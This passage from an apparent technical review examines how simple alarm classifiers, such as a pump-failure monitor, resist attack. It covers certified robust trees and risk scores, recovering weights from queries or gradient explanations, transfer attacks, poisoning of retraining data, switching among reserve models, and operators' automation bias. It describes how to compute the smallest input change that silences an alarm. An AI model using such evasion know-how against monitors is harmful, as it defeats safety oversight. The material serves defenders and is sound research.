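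Separation guarantees a robust tree, but even a tree of limited depth can be too large to read, because the number of branches can double at every level. Moshkovitz and colleagues give an example in which every feature is −1 or +1 and the class depends on whether the number of −1s is odd or even. The classes are well separated, but with d features, a tree needs a size of at least 0.1 × 2ᵈ to reach even 60% accuracy, which is more than 100,000 for 20 features.

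For a small model, they needed a stronger condition, which is that a linear score separates the classes with a margin γ:

y × (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ) ≥ γ, where the absolute weights add up to 1

This means that a linear classifier already withstands every ℓ∞ change smaller than γ, by the flip-distance formula for linear models. When the condition holds, at least one stump is at least about 50% + γ/2 accurate, and boosting can combine such stumps into an accurate model. An ordinary tree can then also be accurate and fairly small, but it may not be robust, because a small change at the first split can send a case into a different branch.

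Moshkovitz and colleagues avoided this by learning a risk score, a points card like the one for rearrest. Each condition adds the same number of points, whatever the other answers are. A risk score is a boosted-stump model with whole-number outputs, so the exact certificate applies to it too.

The BBM-RS algorithm first reverses features where necessary so that higher values always favour the positive class. It then makes the training data harder by lowering every feature of each positive example by a fixed amount, τ, and raising every feature of each negative example by the same amount. Next, it adds conditions of the form "this reading is at least θ", one at a time, giving more weight to examples that the current score gets wrong. The final score predicts the positive class if at least half the conditions hold, counting each condition once for every time the algorithm chose it.

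This produces a monotone score, so an attacker does the most harm to a positive case by lowering every reading by the full budget, and the training data already include examples shifted this way. If the score classifies the shifted example correctly, it also withstands every smaller change to the original. Moshkovitz and colleagues proved that the risk score keeps its accuracy under changes of up to γ/2, half of what the linear classifier withstands. The theorem shows that rounding a robust linear rule into a short list of points need not destroy its robustness, though it doesn't show that thresholds are safer than a linear score.

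They tested the algorithm on 13 datasets, with features scaled from 0 to 1. Their linear classifiers could separate most of the datasets after they removed a modest share of the examples, about 3% for breast cancer and 23% for diabetes. But the margin γ was below 0.001 on six of the datasets, which makes the guaranteed budget almost useless there. The evidence for any robustness on those six has to come from the measured scores.

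Moshkovitz and colleagues measured robustness as the average smallest ℓ∞ change that flipped a correct decision, and readability as the number of splits in a tree or terms in a score. They compared BBM-RS with an ordinary tree, a robust tree trained by Chen and colleagues' method, and LCPA, an algorithm that finds accurate risk scores without accounting for attacks. Each cell below gives accuracy, average flip distance and size, in that order.

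| Data | Ordinary tree | Robust tree | LCPA | BBM-RS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 76%, 0.23, 20.3 | 79%, 0.31, 13.6 | 82%, 0.14, 11.9 | 82%, 0.32, 9.5 |
| Diabetes | 74%, 0.08, 31.2 | 73%, 0.08, 27.9 | 76%, 0.09, 6.0 | 65%, 0.15, 2.1 |
| Spam | 92%, 0.00, 153.9 | 87%, 0.04, 72.3 | 88%, 0.02, 29.5 | 79%, 0.05, 5.6 |

On heart disease, BBM-RS did at least as well as every other method on all three measures. On spam, its accuracy was 13 percentage points lower than the ordinary tree's. On diabetes, it used about two conditions and its accuracy of 65% equals the share of positive cases. It therefore did no better there than always predicting a positive result, and a classifier that rarely changes its answer is useless as a monitor even though it is hard to fool.

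BBM-RS had the best flip distance on 11 of the 13 datasets, outright on five and tied on six. The six ties were on data made up almost entirely of binary features, where a threshold halfway between 0 and 1 automatically gives a flip distance of 0.5, so they show little about the algorithm.

Readability and robustness also rose together on the spam data. When τ went from 0 to 0.25, the average number of conditions fell from 22.5 to 2.3 and the flip distance rose from 0.006 to 0.33. The harder training data ruled out conditions that depended on small differences between readings, so fewer remained. With so few conditions, an engineer would need to check that the score still distinguished spam from ordinary email well enough to be useful.

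### Optimal robust trees

Most tree algorithms are greedy, meaning they choose the best split at the top, then the best splits below it, and never revise earlier splits. This can fail badly when two features are informative only in combination. *Robust Optimal Classification Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (Vos and Verwer, 2021) constructs such a case, in which two greedy methods for robust trees, GROOT and TREANT, could not find a useful first split.

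ROCT searches over all the splits at once. Checking a single tree means following both branches wherever an attacker can move a reading to either side of a threshold. The decision is robust only if every leaf that the case can reach predicts the right class. An operator could check a small tree by hand. ROCT gives these rules to a solver, which looks for the tree with the fewest training examples that an attacker could push into a wrong leaf.

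Vos and Verwer gave each method 30 minutes on each of eight datasets. Six versions of ROCT and the two greedy methods averaged between 69.2% and 73.5% robust accuracy, and the best was a version of ROCT that started from GROOT's tree. Where the solver could prove its tree optimal, GROOT was usually within 5% of the optimum on the training data, although in one case it reached only about 87%. A greedy robust tree is therefore a reasonable first choice, and a solver can reveal the occasional case where it falls far short of the optimum.

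They also showed how to calculate the highest robust accuracy any classifier could have on a given set of examples. Two examples from different classes conflict if the attacker can move both to the same point, because no model can then classify both correctly under attack. An algorithm pairs off as many conflicting examples as it can, using each example only once, and each pair guarantees at least one error. If it finds eight pairs among 100 events, no classifier can have a robust accuracy above 92% on those events.

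On some datasets, optimal trees of depth 1 or 2 reached this limit on the training data, so no opaque model could have been more robust on those examples. On a dataset about blood donors, with ε = 0.1, the limit showed that no classifier could do better than always predicting the more common class.

The main obstacle to optimal trees is computing time. ROCT could prove optimality only up to depth 2 on most datasets and up to depth 4 on some, and Vos and Verwer recommend it for at most a few thousand examples and tens of features. *Anytime Optimal Decision Tree Learning with Continuous Features* (2026) still describes NP-hardness as a severe limit on large datasets and complicated models, even for trees that face no attacker. In *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, Vidal and Ferry (2026) report that better algorithms and hardware have made the best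 mixed-integer programming solvers a thousand to a million times faster since the early 2000s, but they still list scale as an important challenge. Optimal methods are best suited to problems like a monitor with a few dozen features and a shallow tree.

Larger models can also be slow to certify. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos, 2025) compared robust training methods on six datasets. For a given training time, random forests built with GROOT or with Chen and colleagues' splitting rule were clearly the most accurate, both with and without an attack. But certification time grew steeply with the number and depth of a forest's trees, and the methods that combined good results with fast training typically produced models that took a long time to certify. An engineer who wants a proof for every alarm therefore has a practical reason to keep the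 model small.

Gerlach and colleagues also measured how large a change an attacker needs to overturn about 10% of an ordinary forest's correct decisions. On the larger or more complicated datasets, this change seemed to shrink as the trees grew deeper, while the number of trees had little effect. Shallow trees, which are easier to read, therefore also appeared more robust on those datasets.

When several short trees are about equally accurate, the choice among them can also affect robustness. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) altered inputs to attack the optimal sparse tree, then ran the same inputs through other trees in its Rashomon set. The trees whose predictions differed most from the optimal tree's withstood the attack best. A utility could keep such a tree in reserve and switch to it after an attack, but an intruder who learned of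 the reserve tree could plan a new attack against it.

A model can also be made more readable without changing its robustness. Vidal and Ferry describe a method that turns any random forest or boosted model into the smallest single decision tree with identical outputs. Because the outputs match everywhere, the tree and the ensemble have the same robust accuracy at every perturbation budget. If the tree is small, the operator gains a readable rule, but any weakness in the original ensemble remains.

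## What an attacker gains from knowing the model

An attacker who has a linear model or a set of boosted stumps can use the same formulas that an engineer uses to certify it. With the pump monitor's three weights and its intercept, an intruder can calculate the smallest changes to the readings that would silence an alarm, without trial and error that might attract attention. A utility that prefers a readable model might therefore try to keep it secret.

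The utility can keep a readable model secret by showing the weights only to control-room staff. A short model is somewhat easier to leak, because a departing employee can memorise four numbers but not a thousand trees. However, outsiders can often work out a simple model even if nobody leaks it.

### Recovering a model from its answers

Logistic regression converts a score into a probability with a formula that anyone can reverse:

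z = ln(p / (1 − p))

Each probability the model returns gives one linear equation in the weights and the intercept. A model with n readings has n + 1 unknowns, so n + 1 suitable queries determine them all. The pump monitor has three readings, so four queries are enough. With every reading at its usual value, the monitor returns 4.7%, which corresponds to a score of −3, the intercept. Raising vibration alone by one standard deviation gives 26.9%, or a score of −1, so the weight on vibration is 2. Two more queries give the other weights.

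In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) used queries to copy logistic regressions trained on six datasets with between 2 and 112 features. They needed 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and the copies agreed with the originals on every input they tested.

Withholding probabilities and returning only the label, such as "alarm" or "normal", slows the attack but does not prevent it. A label does not give an equation, but an attacker can search for inputs at which the label only just changes, where the score must be close to zero. Lowd and Meek had already described this attack on linear classifiers. When Tramèr and colleagues ran it on their own models, it took about 2,050 queries on average, or 50 times as many as with probabilities. A different method produced copies that agreed with the originals on more than 99% of inputs after an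 average of 827 queries.

More complicated models also take longer to copy. The table compares two models that return probabilities, both trained on the same census records with five classes.

| Model | Unknown parameters | Queries | Agreement on test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 530 | 530 | 100% |
| Neural network, 20 hidden units | 2,225 | 2,225 | 98.7% |
| Neural network, 20 hidden units | 2,225 | 11,125 | 99.96% |

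Copying the network almost perfectly took about 21 times as many queries as copying the logistic regression exactly. Larger networks would presumably take many more, so opacity gives some protection against copying.

Decision trees need a different attack because their output changes in jumps. Tramèr and colleagues used the exact confidence value to identify the leaf each input reached, then varied one feature at a time to find where the leaf changed. They recovered a tree with 26 leaves in 1,150 queries and one with 318 leaves in 29,609. A readable tree can therefore take more queries to copy than a logistic regression with a hundred features. Tramèr and colleagues did not test trees that return only labels.

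These experiments used prediction services, or imitations of them, that accept any input from a paying customer. A control-room alarm is much harder to query, because an outsider would have to falsify sensor readings and see the operator's screen, and each attempt could expose the intrusion. A network monitor that blocks suspicious connections reveals more, since the sender can tell whether a connection went through. A utility can slow an attacker down by restricting who can query the model and how precise its answers are. If outsiders can query the model freely, the utility should not assume that the weights will stay secret.

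### What explanations give away

Explanations can reveal a model faster than its answers do. One of the simplest explanations is the gradient, which shows how much the output would change for a small change in each input. For a linear score, the gradient is the list of weights, and it is the same for every input. A single gradient explanation is therefore enough to learn a linear model, as Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018) point out in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*.

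Revealing the gradient of the probability instead of the gradient of the score does little to hide the weights. When the pump monitor's probability is 62%, the gradient of the probability is 0.47 for vibration, 0.235 for temperature and −0.118 for pressure. Dividing each value by p × (1 − p), which is 0.235, gives weights of 2, 1 and −0.5. A screen that lists each reading's contribution to the score also reveals the weights to anyone who knows the readings, because they can divide each contribution by its reading.

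Opaque models have the same problem. Milli and colleagues analysed networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, each of which outputs a weighted sum of the inputs if the sum is positive and zero otherwise. The network is linear, with a constant gradient, until a unit switches on or off. The gradient then jumps by that unit's contribution. Their algorithm searches along a random line through the input space, locates each jump by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it, and recovers the unit's weights up to sign. It then finds the signs by solving a set of linear equations.

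For h hidden units, this takes a number of queries proportional to h log h, no matter how many inputs the network has. Without gradients, the number of queries must also grow with the number of inputs. The proof assumes that the units' weight vectors are linearly independent, which rules out networks with more hidden units than inputs. For other networks, Milli and colleagues trained a copy to match the gradients they observed. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, this took orders of magnitude fewer queries than learning from predictions.

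A hospital that chose an opaque network to keep its decision rule private would lose much of that privacy if it gave patients or contractors gradient explanations. The result does not automatically extend to SHAP or LIME, which compute explanations differently. Explanations that only the hospital's own staff can see do not create this leak.

### Attacking through a stand-in

An attacker may not need an accurate copy of the model. In the power-grid test, an attacker with historical data but no access to the operator's model still lowered the AUC of both classifiers. How well such an attack transfers depends on how closely the attacker's stand-in model resembles the operator's.

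For linear models, there is an exact formula in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, by Hsu, Chen and colleagues. If an attacker plans the best ℓ2 change of size ε against a stand-in, the real model's score moves in the harmful direction by

ε × ‖w‖₂ × cos(angle between the two sets of weights)

where w is the real model's weights. A perfect copy has an angle of zero and a cosine of 1. Suppose an attacker's stand-in for the pump monitor has weights of 1.8, 1.2 and −0.4 instead of 2, 1 and −0.5. The cosine is 0.992, so silencing the earlier alarm takes an ℓ2 change of 0.62 instead of 0.61. Errors of 10 to 20% in each weight cost this attacker almost nothing.

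Under an ℓ∞ budget, the best attack depends only on the signs of the weights, so any substitute model with the right signs produces exactly the white-box attack. Someone who knows that a failing bearing vibrates more, runs hotter and loses pressure can guess the signs without any data. If the model is secret, the attacker still doesn't know how large a change is needed to silence the alarm, and too large a change may trip a plausibility check.

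The formula also implies that a stand-in is useless when its weights are at right angles to the real model's. Suppose two probes on the same bearing nearly always agree. One model might give the first probe a weight of 2 and ignore the second, while another does the reverse. Both are about equally accurate, but their weights are at right angles, so an attack planned against one has no effect on the other. Keeping the weights secret therefore helps most when several very different models fit the data equally well.

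Hsu and colleagues show that, for trees and other classifiers that return only a label, the error rates of two models on a set of attacked inputs can differ by no more than the share of those inputs on which the models disagree. If the real model disagrees with the stand-in on 5% of the attacked inputs, its error rate is within five percentage points of the stand-in's.

### Tampering with the training data

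Monitors that engineers retrain on recent records can also be attacked by poisoning, in which someone adds false records to the training data. Moreira Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt (2026), in *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression*, simulated an attacker who knew all the genuine training records and chose the readings in the false ones to do as much damage as possible. With false records equal to 5% of the genuine ones, test accuracy fell by 1.4 percentage points on breast cancer data, 13.2 on banknotes and 26.0 on spam. At 20%, the losses were 9.9, 28.7 and 26.7 points. These figures are for an unprotected model, since the training procedure had no step for removing suspicious records. Stronger attacks may exist, because the researchers did not prove that theirs were the most damaging possible. The results show that keeping the weights secret is not enough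 if outsiders can influence the records used for retraining. They do not show that logistic regression is easier to poison than an opaque model, because the study tested only logistic regression.

### How fragile is a single short model?

Much of Hsu and colleagues' study concerns the Rashomon set of near-optimal models. They measured performance as the error rate plus a small penalty for each leaf, which favours short trees. On six datasets about income, bank marketing, credit, reoffending and diabetes, they included trees whose total exceeded the best tree's by no more than a limit set between 0.01 and 0.04. Each set contained between about 100,000 and 1.5 million trees.

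They first asked how well a single short model withstands an attack, and proved a theorem about rule lists, which are if-then rules that the monitor checks in order. The features are yes-or-no, and each rule predicts the more common label among the training records it captures. Suppose a monitor uses this list:

1. If pressure is normal, no alarm.
2. Otherwise, if vibration is high, alarm.
3. Otherwise, no alarm.

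An attacker who reports normal pressure sends every event to the first rule, and no alarm can sound. In general, if the first rule predicts "no alarm" and each rule tests a single feature, changing one feature per event raises the error rate by at least

(real faults that the rules before the first alarm rule do not capture) / (all events)

If 300 of 1,000 events are real faults and the first rule wrongly captures 20 of them, the error rate rises by at least 28 percentage points. When a rule can combine up to k tests and the first alarm rule is number I in the list, the attacker may need up to k + I − 1 changes, which is still a small number for a short list.

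Hsu and colleagues conclude that a rule list can have a low robust error only if the data are very unbalanced. This conclusion can be misleading for monitors. If only 10 of 1,000 events are real faults, the theorem guarantees that the error rate rises by at most one percentage point, but that rise could come from missing every fault the monitor would otherwise have caught. An engineer should therefore measure how many alarms survive an attack as well as the overall error rate.

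The theorem also assumes that the attacker can change any feature to any value. This holds for an attacker who has taken over a sensor, but not for one who can only bias it slightly, because the reading behind a yes-or-no feature may be far from its threshold. If the utility protected the pressure sensor in this example, an attacker could no longer make faults match the first rule, but could still silence the alarm by lowering the vibration reading.

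Hsu and colleagues separately attacked every tree in three of their Rashomon sets, changing one yes-or-no feature per record. All but one of the trees lost at least 60 percentage points of accuracy. This is strong evidence that short trees are vulnerable to an attacker who can change whichever feature matters most. The experiment did not include an opaque model for comparison, so it does not show that short trees are more vulnerable than opaque models.

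### What a short tree reveals about its training data

Short trees limit how much an attacker can learn about the training data. Hsu and colleagues proved that the information a tree carries about its training data grows at most in proportion to its number of leaves times the logarithm of the number of features. The proof counts the possible trees. With four leaves and 20 yes-or-no features, there are at most about 5.1 million different trees, so knowing which one was trained gives an attacker at most about 22 bits of information about the data. A thousand training records, each with 20 such features and a yes-or-no label, can contain 21,000 bits.

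This limit applies to a tree whose leaves give only a label. Engineers often add a probability or a count of training cases to each leaf, which reveals more. The limit also covers the dataset as a whole and does not protect each person equally, since 22 bits could in principle describe one complete record. Still, a hospital that publishes one short tree reveals very little about most of its patients, even though it gives attackers everything they need to plan an evasion.

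### Switching to another tree

If attackers learn the deployed tree, the utility can switch to a reserve tree from the same Rashomon set. Hsu and colleagues call the resulting protection reactive robustness. On all six datasets, the trees that disagreed most with the best tree on ordinary data tended to be the most accurate on inputs altered by Kantchelian and colleagues' exact method. The rank correlation between disagreement and accuracy was above 0.7 on four datasets and weaker on the income and bank-marketing data, where the near-optimal trees may have been less varied.

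Switching also helped with larger models, but only partly. Hsu and colleagues used ten image classifiers that first recognise named concepts and then combine them with a linear rule. The classifiers averaged 97.3% accuracy without an attack. An attack on one model reduced its accuracy to 44.0%, while the other nine averaged 61.7% on the same altered images, so switching to one of them recovered about a third of the lost accuracy.

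Switching trees would probably help a utility less than the experiments suggest. Some of the experiments report the accuracy of whichever tree did best on the attacked inputs, and engineers could identify that tree only if they already knew the correct labels. The attack method also looks for the smallest change that fools the first tree. That change may barely cross the tree's threshold and leave another tree's answer unaffected, but an attacker able to make a larger change could fool both. Switching also comes too late for the first event, because someone has to notice the attack before replacing the model.

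Models that make different predictions can still share a weakness. Two linear models with the same weights but different intercepts will disagree on some events, yet the same change to the inputs harms both. Under an ℓ∞ budget, this is true of all linear models whose weights have the same signs. If all the plausible pump models give vibration and temperature positive weights and pressure a negative one, switching among them changes how far the attacker must shift the readings but not the direction. Reserve models would be more useful if they relied on different sensors, because the attacker would have to break into those as well.

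Finding such a reserve has become easier. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish et al., 2026) describes an algorithm that recovers nearly all of a Rashomon set of short trees, orders of magnitude faster than earlier methods. An engineer can then search the set for a tree with particular features or a particular structure. An attacker with similar historical data could run the same search. Hsu and colleagues found that after they altered up to 6% of the training records, more than 80% of the trees in the original set remained near-optimal. A gray-box attacker could therefore find most of the same candidate trees, but would not know which one the utility had chosen.

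### Releasing more than one model

An organisation might publish several near-optimal models to show regulators that its choice was reasonable. One short tree gives away little about the training data, but a varied collection gives away much more. Suppose a Rashomon set contains N models and an attacker averages the predictions of m of them, chosen at random. Hsu and colleagues proved that the average differs from the true rate of positive cases in the training data, for a given set of readings, by an expected amount of no more than

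√( bias² + (N − m)σ² / ((N − 1)m) )

Here σ is the spread of the models' predictions, and the bias is the gap between the average of all N models and the true rate. If N = 1,000, σ = 0.4 and the bias is zero, the limit is 0.40 for one model, 0.13 for ten and 0.04 for a hundred.

They then tried to reconstruct the training records, using an attack designed for random forests. Releasing trees that differed widely from one another allowed more accurate reconstructions than releasing trees close to the best one. The sparsest single tree revealed less than the densest, but a large enough collection of sparse trees revealed more than a collection of dense ones.

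To balance this leakage against reactive robustness, Hsu and colleagues suggest releasing trees only until the reconstruction error falls a set percentage, such as 35%, below a baseline for the dataset, or until additional trees add little robustness.

| Data | Most trees within the privacy limit | Trees after which robustness gains levelled off |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | 2 | 7 |
| Credit risk (FICO) | 6 | 4 |
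| Diabetes | 120 | 12 |

On the reoffending data, the privacy limit would stop the release well before the organisation gained most of the available robustness. These counts come from models trained on only 100 records, which makes reconstruction unusually practical, and they do not establish safe numbers for a hospital with thousands of patients.

The conflict can also often be avoided, because the leak comes from letting outsiders see the models, and a utility can gain robustness from having other models ready without disclosing them. It can keep a varied collection of trees internally and disclose one or none, which is close to what Hsu and colleagues recommend. Outsiders may still use extraction to learn any model they can query freely.

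### Attacks on several models at once

An attacker who knows two or more of the models can look for a change that fools all of them. Hsu and colleagues tested this with up to ten trees chosen to differ as much as possible. The joint attack did more damage across all the trees than an attack on the best tree alone, but less damage to the best tree. The joint attack became weaker against every tree as they added more targets, probably because few changes could fool such different trees at once.

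They also argue that such attacks are hard to compute, because the attacker has to search through combinations of leaves. This gives little protection to a utility with one reserve model. A tree with five levels of splits has at most 32 leaves, so two trees have at most 1,024 combinations, which a computer can check almost instantly. Ten trees could have about 10¹⁵. Attacking logistic regression models doesn't require this search, because each additional model to fool adds only one linear condition, and standard software solves problems with thousands of them.

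A utility could take a majority vote of many models instead of switching. If an attack has a 20% chance of fooling each of 11 models, and the failures are independent, Hsu and colleagues' bound limits the chance of fooling the majority to 8.6%. But models trained on the same data are unlikely to fail independently. If their failures have a correlation of 0.3, the bound rises to 39%, and adding models cannot bring it below about 35%. An operator would also have to follow 11 trees to understand one alarm, which removes the benefit of choosing a readable model.

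### An operator who has learned one model

Switching keeps each model readable, but the operator can no longer rely on what they learned about the old one. An operator who knows that most alarms start with vibration, and which probe to check first, may find that the new tree starts with pressure. The change would come during a suspected attack, when there is little time to study a new rule. Hsu and colleagues did not test their method with operators, so it is unknown how much switching would hinder them.

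The reserve tree that protects best is also likely to be the least familiar to operators, because the trees that best survived the attack were those that disagreed most with the original. They also disagree with it on genuine events. Two trees that are each wrong on 10% of events can give different answers on as many as 20% of them. After a switch, operators would get alarms for conditions that used to raise none and no longer get some alarms they had come to expect, and they might attribute these differences to the attack.

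A utility could reduce the problem by choosing one reserve model in advance and training operators on both models. It could also run the two together and display both answers, so that someone would check the sensors when the models disagree unusually often. The models also disagree in ordinary operation, so engineers would first have to measure how often and set the warning level above that rate.

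## What readability does for the operator

Knowing a model's rule helps an attacker, so a utility has to ask how much the same knowledge helps its own staff. The benefit usually cited is trust. *Software Engineering for AI-driven Building Operation* (2026) makes this case for facility managers, who are legally responsible for safety and comfort: "An operator who does not trust a system will disable it." A disabled system is no use, however accurate it is. The paper accepts either an interpretable model or a good post-hoc explanation as a remedy for distrust.

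This argument implies only that operators will leave a readable monitor switched on. A safety case needs the stronger claim that people who can read the rule rely on it when it is right and override it when it is wrong. Researchers can test this by giving two groups the same outputs, showing the rule to only one group, and comparing how often each group follows correct and incorrect outputs. If readability only makes people more trusting, the group that sees the rule will follow both correct and incorrect outputs more often, including those an attacker has falsified.

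### Trust that matches the system's ability

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve their goals when that person is uncertain and vulnerable. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can actually do. People who trust a system too much fail to step in, like the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automated navigation malfunctioned. Some paper-mill operators trusted automated controllers too little and lost their benefits by rejecting them.

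An operator's trust can match a monitor's average reliability and still lead to the wrong alarms being accepted. Suppose a monitor's alarms are right 90% of the time and an operator accepts a random 90% of them. The operator's trust looks well matched, but only 82% of the decisions are correct, fewer than if the operator had accepted every alarm. The operator has to reject the 10% that are wrong. Lee and See therefore also ask how well trust follows moment-to-moment changes in a system's ability. This matters most under attack, when a monitor that has been reliable for months may be wrong about a single event.

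Lee and See write that trust in a system rests partly on understanding how it works, as well as on its record and purpose. They expect operators to trust a system if its algorithm is understandable and seems suited to the situation. Readability should therefore raise trust, but it may not make that trust more accurate.

Automation bias is the tendency to let a system's output replace one's own search for information. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring tools, quotes a definition by Mosier and colleagues that covers two kinds of mistake. People make an omission error when they miss a problem because the system did not flag it, which is what an intruder who silences an alarm is counting on. They make a commission error when they wrongly follow the system's advice, and an intruder can exploit this by triggering a false alarm.

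In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, correct computer support reduced prescribing errors by 58.8%, while incorrect support increased them by 86.6%. Experience only partly protects people from incorrect support. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. These figures measure how far a wrong output can mislead people, but not whether seeing the classifier's rule would protect them.

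### Working out what a readable model will do

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four experiments with 3,800 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. They preregistered the experiments, recording their hypotheses before collecting data. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear regression, which computes a weighted sum as logistic regression does but doesn't convert it to a probability.

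The main design had four groups, which differed in whether the model used two features (the number of bathrooms and the floor area) or eight, and in whether participants saw the model's weights or only its output. Everyone saw all eight features of each apartment, and the two models gave the same rounded prediction for nearly every apartment. Any difference in participants' behaviour therefore came from how the researchers presented the model.

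In the first two experiments, participants guessed the model's output before seeing it. Those who saw the two-feature model with its weights came closest by a clear margin. Those who saw all eight weights did worse than every other group, including those who saw no weights. These results support limiting a readable monitor to a few features.

Logistic regression adds a difficulty, because the same weight changes the probability by different amounts depending on the starting probability. In the pump monitor, one standard deviation of extra vibration raises the probability of failure from 5% to 27% if everything else is normal. A second raises it from 27% to 73%. The weight is 2 both times, but the first increase in vibration adds 22 percentage points and the second adds 46.

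Dervovic, Lécué and colleagues (2024), in *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?*, tested whether 36 AI researchers and practitioners at JPMorgan could use a model's coefficients to predict changes in its output. Participants saw the coefficients of small two-feature models, a starting input with its output, and a change to one feature. They had to say whether the output would rise or fall, and by roughly how much. The direction was fairly easy, since it follows from the sign of the weight. When asked for the size of the change in a logistic model, they most often answered "don't know", and most of their other answers were wrong.

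Dervovic and colleagues' remedy keeps the trained weights and replaces the logistic curve with a straight line:

p ≈ 0.5 + z / 5.2, cut off at 0 and 1

For the pump monitor, an increase of one standard deviation in vibration then adds 38 percentage points to the probability, the same increase in temperature adds 19, and in pressure it subtracts 10, from any starting point between the cut-offs. The alarm with a score of 1.4 has a probability of 77% instead of 80%. With this version, participants usually got the size of the change right, and their success rate improved by between 23 and 50 percentage points (95% confidence interval).

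On public datasets about credit and bankruptcy, the straight line typically reduced AUC by 0.003 or less. It also turns probabilities below about 7% into 0% and those above about 93% into 100%, so an operator watching the pump would see 0% both for a quiet bearing and for one that had begun to drift slightly. At a threshold of 50%, however, the line and the curve it replaces sound the alarm in the same cases, because both convert a score of zero to 50%. The change therefore neither helps nor hinders an attacker, and it gives the operator a rule that is easier to use.

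The study probably overstates how hard logistic regression would be for a trained operator. Participants did not know what kind of model they were looking at, so they had to infer the curve from a few examples. A control room could also avoid the curve by displaying the score next to its alarm threshold.

### Following the model and catching its mistakes

Being able to predict a model's output is useful only if it leads to better decisions. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues measured how closely people followed a model by comparing their final price estimates with its predictions. In all three experiments that tested this on ordinary apartments, people who saw the two-feature model with its weights followed their model no more closely than people who saw only the output of the eight-feature model. In the first two experiments, participants made larger errors on average than the model did, so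 following it more closely would have helped.

The researchers also included apartments that the model badly overpriced, such as one with a single bedroom and three bathrooms. The model adds $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. In three of the four experiments, people who saw the model's weights corrected the price less than people who did not, even though seeing the bathroom weight should have made the problem easier to notice.

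| Experiment | People | What was different | Effect of visible weights on correcting the worst mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Less correction |
| 2 | 750 | Prices scaled down to typical American levels | Less correction |
| 3 | 1,000 | People made their own estimates before seeing the model | No significant difference |
| 4 | 800 | Half the people saw a warning about unusual apartments | Less correction without the warning, no significant difference with it |

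Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the weights distracted people from the apartment itself. They also considered anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number already in mind. In the first two experiments, people had just guessed the model's output. Those who saw the two-feature model's weights guessed more accurately, so when the model overpriced an apartment, they had a high number on the screen. But the effect remained in the fourth experiment, which left out the guessing step, so anchoring cannot be the whole explanation.

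The participants were laypeople who were new to the model and earned between $1.00 and $2.50 each. An operator who has used one monitor for a year may no longer find its weights distracting. The experiments still undermine the assumption that showing people the rule is enough for them to catch its errors. They also suggest two inexpensive precautions. A monitor can flag unusual combinations of readings, and staff can record their own judgement before they see its output. Recording a judgement first would suit a ward round better than a grid fault that allows only seconds to respond.

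### Evidence from alarms and intensive care

The studies closest to monitoring have tested post-hoc explanations of opaque models. In *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026) asked 57 people with AI experience to check an XGBoost classifier's alerts about attacks on drones. One group saw only the classifier's verdict, another had a dashboard with SHAP values and other explanations, and a third could question a chatbot that drew on the same explanations. Everyone judged the same 20 alerts, 14 of which the classifier had got right, and gave an answer before and after using the interface.

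| | Verdict only | Dashboard | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the classifier | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| Corrected a wrong first answer when the classifier was right | 35% | 50% | 48% |
| Kept a right first answer when the classifier was wrong | 57% | 29% | 11% |
| Accuracy of the final decisions | 62% | 74% | 71% |

The explanations raised accuracy, but someone who accepted every verdict would have scored 70%. Most of the gain could therefore have come from people agreeing more often with a classifier that was usually right. When the classifier was wrong, people who saw explanations abandoned correct answers much more often. If an attacker made the classifier wrong more often, this extra agreement could lower accuracy instead. With 19 people in each group and wide variation among them, the percentages are rough.

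Working physicians did better in a simulated intensive care unit. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) asked 38 of them to treat six patients each for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The physicians examined a mannequin and its records, chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure, then saw a recommendation they believed came from an AI system. They said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The 83% rises to 92% if requests for a senior colleague's opinion also count as catching the unsafe advice.

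These physicians had committed to a dose before they saw the advice, which may have helped them, and the unsafe doses were extreme enough to stand out. Every recommendation came with four kinds of explanation, so the experiment cannot show whether the explanations contributed. Eye-tracking data hint that they may not have. A companion paper, *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024), reports that 19 physicians looked at the AI screen more when its advice was unsafe, but nearly all the extra attention went to the recommendation itself. The study was too small to rule out a modest increase in attention to the explanations.

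Festor and colleagues also found that physicians did not look back at the patient's monitor or chart any more after unsafe advice than after safe advice. The unsafe doses were obviously wrong, so the physicians had little need to look. If an intruder had falsified a blood-pressure reading, the recommendation might have been reasonable given the false number, and physicians could have found out only by checking the reading against the patient.

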